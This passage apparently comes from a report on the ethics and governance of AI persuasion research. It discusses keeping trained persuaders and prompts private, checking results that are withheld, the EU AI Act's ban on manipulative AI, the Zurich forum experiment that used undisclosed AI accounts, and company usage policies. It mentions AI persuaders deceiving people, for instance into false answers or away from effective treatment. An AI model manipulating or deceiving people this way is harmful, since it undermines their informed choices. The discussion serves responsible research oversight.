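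5. **Keep trained persuaders private.** Weights are the hardest material to control after release, because anyone who has them can run the persuader without a company's monitoring.

Withholding the winning prompt makes replication harder. Small changes of wording can alter a result, and a reader who can't see the prompt can't tell whether it produced better arguments or only told the persuader to use its full word allowance. A second team working from the published method might find a weaker prompt, and nobody would know whether the original claim was wrong or the new search was unlucky.

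When researchers restrict access to a prompt, they can make their results easier to check by asking an independent team to run it and publish the findings, including the effect of deleting each part. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the text but lets a later reader confirm that nobody has changed it. Neither measure lets every sceptical reader check the work. Full publication is probably better for a prompt that barely beats the baseline, because it would help a misuser very little. Restriction makes most sense when a prompt produces a large gain that carries over to new receivers, especially people.

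### Law and company policy

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025.

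A persuader that talks a consenting participant into answering "Mercury" doesn't meet the last condition, but one that talked patients out of an effective treatment could meet all of them.

The Act also exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. The exemption for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so an experiment on a closed survey platform carries much less legal risk than one in a public forum. It is uncertain whether the ban would have covered the Zurich experiment, because the ban took effect only near the end of the study and a regulator would have had to show significant harm from arguments about subjects such as teachers' pay.

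The research exemptions don't remove duties under other laws. European data protection law gives special protection to information about ethnicity and political opinions, both of which the Zurich team inferred from people's posts. The canton of Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo she was concerned about possible violations, but she had not opened a formal investigation at that point.

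Company rules can be stricter than the law. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, OpenAI's 2025 usage policies restrict generating disinformation and false online engagement, and require disclosure when people are interacting with an automated system. An undisclosed account on a forum conflicts with the disclosure rule even if an ethics board has approved it. A controlled test with consenting adults is much closer to ordinary research, but its requests for persuasive false explanations can look like attempted fraud to the company monitoring them. Evaluators who use a hosted model should therefore describe the test to the developer and get written permission first. Using an open-weight model avoids this monitoring, but the licence may still restrict deceptive uses, and evaluators have the same duties to participants.
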